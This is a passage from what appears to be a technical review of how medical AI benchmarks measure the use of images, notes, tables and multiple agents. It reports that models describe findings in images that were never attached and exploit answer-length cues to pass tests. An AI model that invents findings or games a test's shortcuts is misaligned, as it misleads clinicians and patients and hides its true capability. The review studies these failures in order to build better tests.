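| Image and options | 43.84% | 52.3% |
| Options only | 29.71% | 32.1% |

Without the image, the open models lost fewer than nine points and kept almost four fifths of their advantage over guessing. GPT-5.4 lost more, nearly 12 points, while Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model, lost only about three, so the stronger model was not simply better at using text.

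The open models scored about eight points above guessing when they saw only the answer options. In one of the datasets, MedThinkVQA, the correct option was longer than the other four in 38.5% of questions, compared with the 20% expected if length were unrelated to correctness. Wang and colleagues also trained a small model on answer options without any questions or images, and it scored 57.8% on this dataset.

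To test whether models use such cues, the researchers made matched repairs, each of which changes one cue in a question and leaves its medical content alone. Any change in accuracy should then come from the cue. For example, if the correct option was the longest, GPT-5.4 lengthened one or two wrong options without making them correct. The models then answered each version, original and repaired, 20 times.

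| Cue removed | Pairs of questions | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct option is the longest | 306 | −6.58 points |
| Only the correct option mentions a place, direction or similar detail | 101 | −4.77 points |
| Wrong options use words such as "always" or "only" | 101 | −3.50 points |

A repair could also lower accuracy by making a wrong option more plausible. To avoid this when testing length, Wang and colleagues shortened the correct option instead of changing the wrong ones, and showed the models only the options. The models then chose the correct option 6.79 points less often. In 21 cases where the text had not changed, the difference was close to zero. This is good evidence that length itself influences the models.

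But the effect is too small to explain most of the 53.96%. The correct option was the single longest in 21.6% of questions. If repairing those questions lowered accuracy on them by 6.58 points, overall accuracy would fall by about 1.4 points. By contrast, adding the question text to the options raised accuracy by 24 points. Most of the models' accuracy without images came from the clinical description and whatever they had learned about similar cases.

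### Does the cleaned-up subset solve the problem?

Wang and colleagues also selected 1,000 questions with fewer shortcuts, a subset called MedQA-MM. Without the image, the models scored 5.21% on it. Most of these questions have five options, so a model with no useful clues should score about 20%. The 5.21% score therefore doesn't prove that the text no longer helps.

A score this far below chance almost certainly comes from how the researchers selected the questions. They kept 22.6% of 4,432 candidates, based partly on scores for "difficulty" and "visual dependence". Suppose a model guesses at 1,000 five-option questions and gets 200 right by luck. If the researchers then discard those 200, the same guesses will score 0% on the other 800, even though those questions still contain all their original clues. If the model tends to repeat its answers on a second run, it will still score well below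 20%. Refusals to answer without an image could also lower the score, but the models still averaged 54% on the full set.

Selecting questions that models get wrong also favours those in which the text points to the wrong answer. This may explain why models scored slightly lower on the subset when given the question text, image and options (26.59%) than when given only the image and options (28.47%). This selection also favours faulty questions. When medical experts examined 70 errors, they attributed 29 mainly to a problem with the question or its data.

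The 5.21% therefore shows that these questions are hard for models like the ones tested, but not that they require the image. A better check would use models that played no part in selecting the questions. If those models scored near 20% from the text alone, that would suggest the text contains few clues to the answer. A much lower score would suggest that the text misleads them.

### Descriptions of images that nobody attached

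A model may answer a question about an image without mentioning that the image is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, and sent them to models without any images. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. With a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate was 90–100% for most models.

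GPT-5 wrote a normal report for a chest X-ray that didn't exist, and Gemini 3 Pro reported a large stroke on a non-existent brain scan. If an image fails to download, an agent could therefore report a false finding and treat it as fact in later steps. Asadi and colleagues accessed these 2025 models through the companies' programming interfaces. The same models noticed a missing image more often in the companies' chat apps.

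Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six existing tests without the images, and report that the models kept 70–80% of their usual scores on average. This ratio exaggerates the problem because it counts lucky guesses. One of the tests, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions. A model that scores 75% with images and guesses at random without them would score about 50%, which is two thirds of its usual score.

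Random guessing would score about 20% on MedXpertQA-MM, which has five options per question. GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 43.9% without, so it kept 67% of its score but only 52% of its advantage over guessing. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 77.8% to 37.9%, keeping 49% of its score and 31% of its advantage. Asadi and colleagues write that in every case the score without images was larger than the gain from adding them, but by these numbers Gemini 3 Pro gained slightly more from images (39.9 points) than it scored without them (37.9%).

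Researchers trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a test about chest X-rays, without showing it any images. On new questions from the same test, it beat the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions must therefore contain strong patterns that help a model answer without the images. But the radiologists hadn't practised on 100,000 of the questions, and the result doesn't show that the leading models had learned the same patterns.

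Ordinary training does little to prevent this behaviour, according to Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. They express what an image adds to a question as:

value of the image = *H*(answer | question) − *H*(answer | question, image)

*H* stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose the image settles the answer. If the question leaves "yes" and "no" equally likely, the image provides 1 bit of information. If the question already makes "yes" 90% likely, the image provides only 0.47 bits. This value is also the most that using the image can lower a model's training loss, so a model that ignores the image is penalised very little when the answer is easy to predict from the question.

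### When clinical text is a fair clue

A model can legitimately use text to predict what an image shows. A doctor who reads that a lifelong smoker has lost weight and is coughing up blood will expect a mass on the X-ray. A model that predicts a mass from the same history is using medical knowledge, and it would be worse if it ignored the history. Wang and colleagues accept this, and treat a detail as a shortcut only if it lets the model bypass the skill that the question is meant to test.

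The reply is a good one if the claim is only that the system answers accurately, and if the test uses the same text doctors would have in practice. Then it doesn't matter much which source the answer came from.

A system can score well on image questions without reading the images if it can guess the answers from the patient's history. Suppose that out of 100 patients with a typical history of lung cancer, 80 have a mass. A system that always answers "mass" scores 80% but is wrong about all 20 patients for whom the X-ray should have changed the doctor's mind. A system can also use clues that exist only in tests, such as the length of an answer option. And the person who writes a test case usually knows the diagnosis and picks details that fit it, so a written case may predict the diagnosis much better than a real admission note would.

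*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 175 items from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image quiz that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. The text was often just "What is the diagnosis?" and five options.

| Model | With image | Without image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% |

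Guessing would score 20%, so the models were getting information from somewhere other than the case. The quiz is public, so some of the answers may have been in their training data. The answer options also seem to help. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with ones from unrelated questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%.

GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the image because it usually refused to answer. That was the right response, and it earned the lowest score.

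### Tests that are harder to pass by accident

Researchers can change a test so that a system has to use the right evidence to pass. For the invented patient, they could make these changes:

| Change to the test | What a reliable agent would do |
| --- | --- |
| Withhold her notes | Report that it can't confirm whether she still takes the thiazide |
| Replace her chest X-ray with a normal one from another patient | Stop listing a lung mass as a possible cause |
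| Change "stopped a month ago" to "takes it every morning" | Make the thiazide the leading explanation |
| Ask for the evidence as well as the answer | Cite the admission note for the stopped drug |

Withholding her notes is a source removal test, in which researchers run the same questions without one source and see how the score changes. On the 100 ward questions, a perfect system would score 100% with access to every source, 60% without the tables, and 20% without the notes.

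Withholding one source at a time can miss a source that matters. If a fact is in both the notes and the tables, withholding either one won't change the score, so researchers should also test each source alone. Asadi and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 usually scored lower when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. A test that only uses prompts announcing the missing image and asking for a guess will underestimate how much a model can do without the image.

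Researchers could try to fix a test by deleting every question that a model answers correctly without the image. Asadi and colleagues did this with three models and removed 74% of MedXpertQA-MM. But if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), so many of the deleted questions could have been answered by luck. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating scores on the remaining questions as absolute measures.

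Swapping in another patient's image tests whether the model responds to what the image shows. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, did this with three versions of a small open model on 400 questions. They calculated two measures:

visual reliance = accuracy with the right image − accuracy with a wrong image

image sensitivity = share of answers that change when the image changes

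A model's image sensitivity can fall even as its accuracy and visual reliance rise. On VQA-RAD, further training with medical images raised the model's accuracy from 54% to 63% and its visual reliance from 9 to 17 points, but lowered its image sensitivity from 43% to 29%. Each figure is based on only 100 questions.

Low sensitivity doesn't prove that a model ignores images. If half of all patients have a normal liver, a perfect reader asked "Is the liver normal?" would change its answer for only half of the random swaps. Visual reliance is an average, so gains can offset losses. Before the extra training, the right image corrected the model's answer in 26.8% of all 400 questions and made a correct answer wrong in 14%, for a net gain of about 13 points. A better test would use replacement images that should change the answer, and count gains and losses separately.

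For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that made a previously wrong option correct, and left the text unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they present as a sign of brittleness. But 51.7% is well above the 20% expected from guessing, so GPT-5 often followed the new image. Some of the new images may simply have been harder to read.

The same idea works for text. The answer should change if researchers change a decisive fact, such as whether the patient still takes a drug, but not if they change something irrelevant, such as the length of an answer option.

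EHRNote-ChatQA grades the evidence as well as the answer, which can catch answers that are correct by luck. A model can still find a suitable citation after reaching its answer some other way, so grading the evidence works best alongside tests that alter the facts.

Finally, a test should reward a model for reporting that a source is missing. Many tests give the model no way to do this. The basic prompt in *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), which tests models on blank and unrelated images, asks for an answer with no explanation. Adding an "Unknown" option may not help either. When Gu and colleagues replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", GPT-5's score without the image rose by about five points, roughly the gain expected if the model had just ruled out "Unknown".

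The scoring has to make guessing unattractive. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *c* points. A model that is right with probability *p* gains by guessing whenever *p* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *c*. For a blind guess among five options, a penalty above 0.25 makes declining the better choice. GPT-5 was right 37.7% of the time without the image, so it would need a penalty above 0.61.

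Training can also teach models to decline to answer when an image is blank or wrong. Ahmed and colleagues showed models each question with the right image, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind and one from a different field, and trained them to answer only when the image was right. They then tested 15 versions of 10 models on new questions. When the image was blank or wrong, the models answered as if it were valid in 45–88% of cases before training and 3–18% afterwards. Training on general refusals did not have this effect.

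As a side effect, the models sometimes declined to answer when the image was valid. The researchers trained one model four times, and it declined on 3.5% to 25% of valid images, depending on the run. A test that included only missing images would not detect these errors, and a model that always declined would get a perfect score on it.

Most of the remaining errors involved an incorrect image of the expected type, such as another patient's chest X-ray. A hospital shouldn't rely on the model to detect that mistake, since ordinary software can check the patient number stored with the image.

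## Does adding sources improve the answer, and should one agent read them all?

How much a source is worth depends on what the agent has already read. A pharmacy list copied from the medication table is useful to an agent that hasn't opened the table and useless to one that has. Information theory measures this with conditional mutual information, the average drop in uncertainty about the answer when source B joins source A:

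value of B after A = *H*(answer | A) − *H*(answer | A, B)

*H* is entropy, as in the formula for the value of an image, and is 0 when the answer is certain.

Suppose a drug harms every patient who also has a certain symptom, and nobody else. The medication table shows who takes the drug, and the notes show who has the symptom. Half of all patients take the drug, half have the symptom, and the two are independent, so the drug harms a quarter of patients. Before reading either source, an agent has 0.811 bits of uncertainty about whether a given patient is harmed.

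If the agent reads the table first, it can rule out harm for the half of patients who don't take the drug. For the other half, harm is as likely as not, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. The average across all patients falls from 0.811 bits to 0.5, so the table has supplied 0.311 bits. The notes would also have supplied 0.311 bits if the agent had read them first. After the table they supply 0.5 bits, because they settle every case the table left open.

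The copied pharmacy list looks just as good as the notes when someone tests it alone:

| Source | Value alone | Value after the medication table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notes with the symptom | 0.311 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Copied pharmacy list | 0.311 bits | 0 bits |

Two sources can even answer a question together when neither helps alone. For example, the notes might show whether each patient needs a blood thinner, and the table whether each patient takes one. If half need one, half take one, and the two are unrelated, either source alone leaves a 50% chance that a patient's prescription matches their need. Both sources together always show whether it does.

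The formula assumes a perfect reader, who never does worse with another source. A real model can do worse with more evidence, as GPT-5.5 did when it read a chest X-ray alongside a misleading note. The formula also gives all uncertainty the same weight, whether or not the answer would change the patient's treatment.

### Every combination of 11 sources

*Integrated multimodal artificial intelligence framework for healthcare applications* (Soenksen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) tested combinations of sources on a large scale before language-model agents existed. Its system, HAIM, converts each source into a list of numbers, joins the lists and trains a conventional prediction model on the result. The models used data from 7,279 hospital stays in MIMIC to predict ten findings on chest X-rays, death within 48 hours and discharge within 48 hours.

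Eleven sources can be combined in 2,047 ways, and the researchers trained a model for each. For the X-ray findings, they left out the radiology reports because the correct answers came from them, leaving 1,023 models per finding. In total, they trained 14,324 models.

On average, AUROC rose with the number of sources, though each new source tended to add less. Soenksen and colleagues report gains of 6–33% over the average single-source model, not the best one. If one source scores 0.80 and another 0.60, a combined model that scores 0.80 beats their average by 14% but does no better than the stronger source alone. Some of the diminishing returns also came from how sources were counted, because four of the 11 were different numerical descriptions of the same chest X-rays.

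To compare sources, the researchers calculated each one's Shapley value, which is the average amount it adds across every order in which the sources could be added. In the drug example, the table adds 0.311 bits if it comes first and 0.5 bits if it comes second, so its Shapley value is about 0.41 bits. Images contributed most to the X-ray findings, and measurements over time contributed most for deaths and discharges.

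### What each source added for a language model

HAIM trained a new model for every combination, whereas an agent usually has to work with whatever sources it finds, without training for the task. *AgentRx* (Al Jorf and Shamout, 2026) tested language models this way on intensive care patients from MIMIC. The models had to predict, after the first 48 hours of intensive care, whether a patient would die in hospital and whether the stay would exceed seven days. The test set for deaths had 4,925 cases.

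The models could receive up to four sources:

- **Patient summary:** age, sex and medical history, taken from the discharge note but limited to what was known before intensive care.
- **Chest X-ray:** the latest one from the 48 hours.
- **Radiology reports:** all reports from the 48 hours, including those on CT, MRI and ultrasound scans.
- **Measurements:** 17 variables over time, such as blood pressure, oxygen and level of consciousness, written out as text.

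The table shows the AUROC for predicting deaths as each of three models, working alone, received more sources. All three have about 7 billion parameters. Qwen is a general model, and the other two have extra medical training.

| What the model received | Qwen | HuatuoGPT | LLaVA-Med |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient summary | 0.667 | 0.692 | 0.642 |
| Summary and X-ray | 0.671 | 0.695 | 0.658 |
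| Summary, X-ray and reports | 0.732 | 0.742 | 0.734 |
| All four | 0.756 | 0.762 | 0.741 |

Adding sources helped all three models, but the size of each gain doesn't reliably show how useful the source is. Only 1,174 of the 4,925 cases had an X-ray, so even a clear benefit for those patients would barely change the overall score. About 90% had radiology reports, which also cover other scans, so the increase from 0.671 to 0.732 when reports were added doesn't mean that a written report is more useful than the X-ray it describes.

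The experiment also added the sources in one fixed order, with the measurements last. When Qwen received only one source, it scored 0.684 with the reports, 0.666 with the summary, 0.662 with the measurements and 0.538 with the X-ray. The measurements were almost as informative as the summary on their own, but adding them last raised the score by only 0.024. They might have raised it more if they had been added before the reports, which probably describe some of the same problems.

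The mortality study by Kim and colleagues, described earlier, found nearly the opposite, with the X-ray improving the predictions and its report making them slightly worse. But the model already had a summary of the discharge note, which usually describes what the scans found, so the report mostly repeated known information, much like the copied pharmacy list. In AgentRx, by contrast, the patient's earlier history couldn't contain the results of new scans.

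Extra sources can also improve a model's ranking of patients without making its probabilities more accurate. In predicting long stays, Qwen's AUROC rose from 0.603 with the summary to 0.714 with all four sources, but its calibration error rose from 10.5 to 41.1 percentage points. Al Jorf and Shamout conclude from the predictions of death that a single agent's calibration improves with more sources, but even those results are weak evidence. Qwen's calibration error barely changed (2.5 to 2.3 points), HuatuoGPT's fell from 16.6 to 4.9, and LLaVA-Med's rose from 75.5 to 83.5.

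The four sources contain much more information about deaths than these models extracted. MedPatch, an earlier system that the same researchers trained on such data, reached an AUROC of 0.877 for deaths and 0.844 for long stays. The language models were not behind when given only the patient summary. HuatuoGPT reached 0.700 after seeing two examples, compared with 0.680 for a trained text model. They fell behind when the other sources were added. One likely reason is that language models are poor at reading long series of numbers, which AgentRx also shortened to fit the prompt. Larger models may do better, but AgentRx did not include any.

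Adding sources did not help with every task. When identifying patients with chronic kidney disease, Qwen scored 0.968 from the notes alone, while a vote that included other sources scored 0.959. A patient's history often names a chronic disease, so an X-ray adds little. MedPatch, which used several sources, scored lower on this task (0.807) than a trained model that read only text (0.878).

### Removal tests on newer systems

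A source can matter much more for a particular disease than it does on average. *EarlyDx* (2026) tested a small model that lists diagnoses for emergency patients, withholding one source at a time on 2,000 visits. Overall, F1 fell by 9 points without radiology, 5 without laboratory results and 3 without the patient's history. But removing radiology lowered F1 by 37 points for fractures and 22 for pneumonia, and removing laboratory results lowered it by 16 for acute kidney injury. Removing the heart tracing (ECG) had little effect on average but lowered F1 by 6 points for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that doctors diagnose from the ECG.

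These figures measure how much one trained model relies on each source. A model trained without radiology might learn to use the other sources better, so its score could fall by less.

Evidence from larger models is limited. *IMCBench* (2026) scored the safety of models' answers in medical conversations about an image, then removed the image in 150 scenarios per model. Without it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.29 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.49). GPT-5.2 scored 0.17 points lower (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.40), a drop that could be chance. The intervals overlap too much to show which model depends more on images.

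*TRACER* (2026) tested an agent on questions about two hospital stays, adding tools in stages. Some of the questions require video. With text alone, Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models, scored 39.3%. Its score rose to 52.4% with a timeline, then to 55.8% after adding reports, 69.9% after adding the health record and 76.9% after adding video. Only the gain from reports was small enough to be plausibly due to chance.

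Much of this overall gain came from questions that could not be answered without the new source. On questions about the record alone, access to the record raised the agent's score from 38.5% to 100%. Questions designed to need both the record and video are a better test of combining sources. On these, access to the record raised the score from 30% to 75%, but adding video brought no measurable benefit. The score was then 72.5%, a drop that may be only one or two answers.

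A weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, did worse on some questions when it was given another source. Its score on one group of video questions fell from 48.8% to 36.2% after it received tools for the health record. It may have relied less on the timeline and reports once it had the new tools.

### One reader, a vote or a debate

The AgentRx results so far come from a single agent that read every source in one prompt. Al Jorf and Shamout also divided the work among several copies of a model. In one design, a vote, each copy reads one source and gives a probability, and the system averages the probabilities. In a second, a debate, each copy reads one source, and the copies discuss the patient until they agree or run out of rounds. In a third, called Traj-CoA, several copies each read part of the measurements and build up a shared memory, which a final agent reads together with the other sources.

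| Predicting deaths from all four sources | Qwen AUROC | Qwen calibration error | HuatuoGPT AUROC | HuatuoGPT calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent reads everything | 0.756 | 2.3 points | 0.762 | 4.9 points |
| Specialists vote | 0.748 | 11.1 points | 0.711 | 5.0 points |
| Specialists debate | 0.631 | 9.1 points | 0.628 | 10.9 points |
| Traj-CoA | 0.762 | 3.9 points | 0.744 | 6.5 points |

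One reader was clearly better than the vote for HuatuoGPT, but for Qwen the difference in AUROC was well within the margin of error. Giving more weight to the specialists with better sources hardly helped, raising the AUROC of Qwen's vote to 0.750.

Whether voting by several agents or a single agent gives better probabilities depends on the task and the model. Voting made Qwen's probabilities of death much less accurate, and Al Jorf and Shamout present this as a general weakness of systems with several agents. But in their results for long stays, voting cut Qwen's calibration error from 41.1 to 4.6 points and HuatuoGPT's from 41.8 to 8.7, with little change in AUROC. Voting also improved how well LLaVA-Med ranked patients for long stays, with an AUROC of 0.674 compared with 0.613 for a single agent.

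The debate did worst, but this is weak evidence against discussion. The Qwen specialists agreed in the first round in all 4,925 cases, so they never debated. With MedGemma, a smaller medical model, 75 of 76 initial disagreements ended in agreement, always on the initial majority view. The LLaVA-Med specialists failed to reach agreement in about half of the cases.

The researchers also ran a debate in which every agent received all four sources. Qwen scored 0.707, compared with 0.631 when each specialist had one source and 0.756 when a single agent read all four. So part of the loss seems to come from splitting up the evidence and part from the debate procedure.

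### What a conclusion leaves out

The drug example shows why a vote can rank patients well and still give poor probabilities. Suppose one specialist reads the medication table, another reads the notes, and each correctly estimates the risk of harm from its own source:

| Patient has | Table specialist | Notes specialist | Average | True risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug and symptom | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
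| Drug only | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Symptom only | 0% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The average ranks every patient who will come to harm above every patient who won't, so its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its calibration error is 25 points. A rule that triggers above 50%, like the one AgentRx's voting procedure uses for yes-or-no answers, would never raise an alarm.

In the blood-thinner example, voting does no better than chance. Each specialist can only answer 50% for every patient, so the average is always 50% and the AUROC is 0.5. No other formula for combining the specialists' probabilities would help, because those probabilities are the same for every patient. One agent that read both sources would get every patient right.

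Specialists could pass on their findings along with their estimates, but they would have to know which findings matter. In the invented case of the woman with low sodium, a specialist that reads only her medication table would report an active thiazide as the likely cause. A specialist that reads only her notes might summarize her confusion and leave out her daughter's remark about an old blood-pressure drug. An agent would see that the remark matters only if it knew the table still lists the drug.

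### Two systems in which specialists did better

In *Multi-Agent Intelligence for Multidisciplinary Decision-Making in Gastrointestinal Oncology*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) modelled an AI system on the meetings where cancer specialists discuss a patient. They used 2,174 cases from two Shanghai hospitals and set aside 500 for testing. In the system, separate agents read the patient's history, images from endoscopy (a camera passed into the gut), radiology reports and laboratory results. Each agent writes structured findings, and a central agent turns these into a report with a diagnosis and treatment plan.

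Before the central agent writes its report, the system checks for conflicts. If the endoscopy and radiology agents differ by more than one level on how far the tumour has spread, the system flags the disagreement for confirmation by pathology. It also checks treatments against laboratory limits.

Three senior oncologists scored the reports without knowing which system had written each one. On average, they gave this system 4.60 out of 5 and a single model 3.76. The largest difference was in reasoning (4.65 against 3.48), and medical accuracy was also higher (4.58 against 3.72). Zhang and colleagues don't state how many of the test cases the oncologists scored.

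The single model was a fairer baseline than most, because it was the same Qwen-3-32B that most of the agents used and was trained on the same cases. But Qwen-3-32B is a text model, and the paper does not explain how it received the endoscopy images. The specialists were also trained on extra examples, which another language model created by breaking down the finished reports into what each specialist should have written. The gain could therefore come from better access to the images, from the extra examples or from writing down findings before drawing a conclusion. A single agent could also write down its findings first.

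Removing parts of the system gives some idea of what mattered:

| Version | Oncologists' score |
| --- | --- |
| Full system | 4.60 |
| Without the conflict check | 4.35 |
| Without laboratory results | 4.32 |
| Without endoscopy | 4.18 |
| Without radiology reports | 3.88 |
| Without the patient's history | 3.65 |

The conflict check contributed almost as much as the laboratory results, although it adds no new evidence. It is also a simple rule that developers could add to a single-agent system.

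*Cerebra* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines specialists differently to assess the risk of dementia. Each specialist has its own conventional prediction model, trained on coded records, notes or images, and a language model coordinates the specialists. The table compares Cerebra with its best single specialist at predicting a new dementia diagnosis in patients from NYU Langone, a New York hospital group. AUPRC, which combines precision and recall, is low throughout because few of the patients developed dementia.

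| Period | AUROC, all sources | AUROC, best source | AUPRC, all sources | AUPRC, best source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 0.751 | 0.719 | 0.087 | 0.095 |
| 2 years | 0.755 | 0.719 | 0.156 | 0.122 |
| 3 years | 0.801 | 0.735 | 0.201 | 0.174 |

This is better evidence than HAIM's for using several sources, because it compares the combination with the best single source rather than the average one. The advantage was smaller on other tasks. For diagnosing existing dementia, combining sources raised AUROC by 1.1 to 4.1 points across four groups of patients, but raised AUPRC in only two.

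Cerebra is much weaker evidence that specialists are better than one reader. Liu and colleagues compared it with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and the small MedGemma model. All three received the same data as text, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.68. However, they had no training on the task, while Cerebra's specialists had been trained on data from thousands of patients. The comparison mostly repeats the AgentRx finding that trained prediction models beat prompted language models. Testing whether it helps to split the sources among specialists would have required comparing Cerebra with one model trained on all the sources together.

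They did compare several ways of combining the specialists. In the one that worked best, the specialist with the highest risk estimate makes a proposal, and those with the lowest estimates review it. This beat taking the average, minimum or maximum, and also beat a discussion among all the specialists as equals. However, the final estimate has to lie between the specialists' lowest and highest estimates. For the patient with both the drug and the symptom, both specialists would estimate 50%, so the final estimate would also have to be 50%, although the true risk is 100%.

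Six doctors also predicted the three-year risk of dementia for 40 patients each, half of them with Cerebra's help. Their accuracy was 65.8% without it and 83.3% with it. Half the patients were at high risk, a far higher share than a doctor would normally see. Even without Cerebra, the doctors received summarized findings from the available sources, so the improvement may come more from Cerebra's risk estimates than from additional evidence.

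### Several agents reading the same material

Many systems give their agents different roles, such as cardiologist and kidney specialist, but have them all read the same text. *MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared several such systems with single language models and with conventional models trained for each task. The table lists the best result of each kind.

| Task | Conventional model | One language model | Several agents |
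| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical exam questions | 36.6% | 89.9% | 85.3% |
| Questions about pathology images | 91.4% | 74.5% | 75.9% |
| Questions about radiology images | 89.1% | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| Deaths in MIMIC (AUROC) | 0.943 | 0.860 | 0.829 |

Several agents beat one language model on radiology images, but the conventional models did far better than both on images and on predicting deaths. The last row compares GPT-4o, the best single model, with agents that used DeepSeek-V3, which scored 0.769 alone. Using several agents seems to have improved DeepSeek-V3's score by six points, though with only 200 patients this could be chance. Switching to GPT-4o would have helped more.

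Zhu and colleagues found the clearest benefit from using several agents in data analysis. On 12 tasks to build a prediction model from one hospital's data, a single language model solved one and produced no result for six. The best multi-agent system solved five and produced no result for one. But the multi-agent systems could run their code and react to errors, while the single model was only asked to write code. The difference may therefore be due more to the tools than to the number of agents.

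*D2MDT* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a discussion between agents with trained prediction models, using structured records from MIMIC. Agents representing different hospital departments discuss the patient, drawing on medical references, and a final model combines their report with the trained models' output. The system predicted deaths with an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.871 for RETAIN, a conventional model without agents, and 0.733 for MedGemma when it was given the record in a prompt. The discussion therefore added almost nothing to the ranking of patients by risk. AUPRC rose from 57.4% for RETAIN to 65.3%, so the discussion may have helped to identify the few patients who died, but each figure had a margin of error of about five points.

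### When the record is too long for one reader

The case for a single agent is strongest when everything fits comfortably in one prompt. In AgentRx, the data barely fit. InternVL, a fourth model, could not take the measurements as input at all, and the researchers shortened the longest series to the first 100 and last 400 time points. The average MIMIC record in FHIR-AgentBench is far longer, at about 3 million tokens, so developers have to divide the reading of such records somehow.

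The results for Traj-CoA suggest doing this without leaving the decision to a vote. Traj-CoA was the best multi-agent design for both Qwen and HuatuoGPT, and the only one whose final agent read most of the sources itself. Specialist agents can shorten the material, as long as the final agent gets evidence it can compare across sources. For the woman with low sodium, the agent that reads her notes could return every sentence about a drug, with its date and location, along with its own view of the cause. The final agent could then match the daughter's remark with the thiazide in the medication table, and check the original note if the date was unclear.

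Hospitals may have other reasons to keep the reading separate. Al Jorf and Shamout note that specialists could work inside separate databases, which would avoid moving large amounts of patient data. Cerebra removes identifying details and sends summaries, instead of whole records, to its language model. But if a hospital allows only a risk estimate to leave each database, no final agent can detect a problem like the blood-thinner mismatch, which requires combining details from different sources.

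## Is it better to give a model the evidence or let it search?

In 2024, language models diagnosed patients less accurately when they had to request the evidence than when researchers put it all in the prompt. The newest models do slightly better when they search the record themselves, mainly if the record is long. The size of the gain depends on whether they would otherwise be given the last day's entries, the whole record or passages chosen by a search program.

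### When models had to ask for the tests

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 2,400 MIMIC patients who came to the emergency department with abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). In one version of the test, the model received the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and imaging reports all at once, while in the other it received only the history and had to request the rest.

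| Model | Correct with everything supplied | Correct when requesting evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |

Some of the loss came from tests the models never requested. OASST often failed to request pancreatic enzymes, the main blood test for pancreatitis, and diagnosed only 44.1% of the pancreatitis cases. WizardLM requested a physical examination in 63.9% of all cases.

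But giving the models all the evidence didn't produce the best results either. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on cholecystitis was 18.5 points higher when it received only the history and radiology reports than when it received everything. Changing the order of the same information changed its accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 points. These models therefore did best with a small amount of well-chosen evidence, but which evidence worked best depended on the disease, which a doctor wouldn't know before making the diagnosis.

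All three models are versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Hager and colleagues could not test GPT-4 because MIMIC's rules at the time barred researchers from sending the data to outside companies. The models also did poorly on basic tasks. When given a low laboratory result and the normal range, Llama 2 Chat recognised that the result was low only 26.5% of the time.

### The same questions with and without a search

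*ClinSeekAgent* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with two much newer models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It uses 1,800 text questions about MIMIC patients, of which 720 are about a risk, such as death in hospital, and 1,080 are about what comes next, such as the next diagnoses, drugs or orders. Another 989 questions combine the record with chest X-rays. For the questions about what comes next, the correct answer is whatever the record shows, so a model scores well by predicting what doctors did, whether or not it was the best care.

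The models answered each question in two ways. With curated input, they received the evidence that came with the original benchmark. With search, they received only the patient number, the prediction cut-off, 16 tools for the patient's record and, for questions with X-rays, another six for images. They typically needed 5 to 10 rounds of requests, using the results of each round to decide what to request next.

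Wu and colleagues applied the cut-off by when each entry became available, a stricter rule than the original benchmarks used. One question, set at 16:18, is whether a patient will die in hospital. The patient died at 21:56 that day. The original benchmark included the discharge summary, which mentions the death, because the summary's official time was midnight at the start of that day. Staff stored it the next morning, so Wu and colleagues withheld it.

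They also tested two other ways of giving the models access to the whole record. In one, they put everything from before the cut-off into the prompt, dropping the oldest entries if it exceeded 100,000 tokens. In the other, the model had the same search tools but had to send all its requests at once before answering. The table shows the F1 scores.

| How the model got its evidence | Opus 5, text | Sol, text | Opus 5, with X-rays | Sol, with X-rays |
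| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curated input | 61.7 | 57.8 | 66.5 | 60.0 |
| Full record in one prompt | 62.6 | 59.6 | 66.6 | 60.3 |
| One round of searches | 58.5 | 57.6 | 62.6 | 61.2 |
| Repeated search | 63.9 | 59.3 | 68.8 | 62.5 |

Repeated search beat curated input by about two points in every column. This difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Over five runs with Sol, the advantage averaged 2.0 points on text (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1) and 2.7 points with X-rays (1.5 to 4.0).

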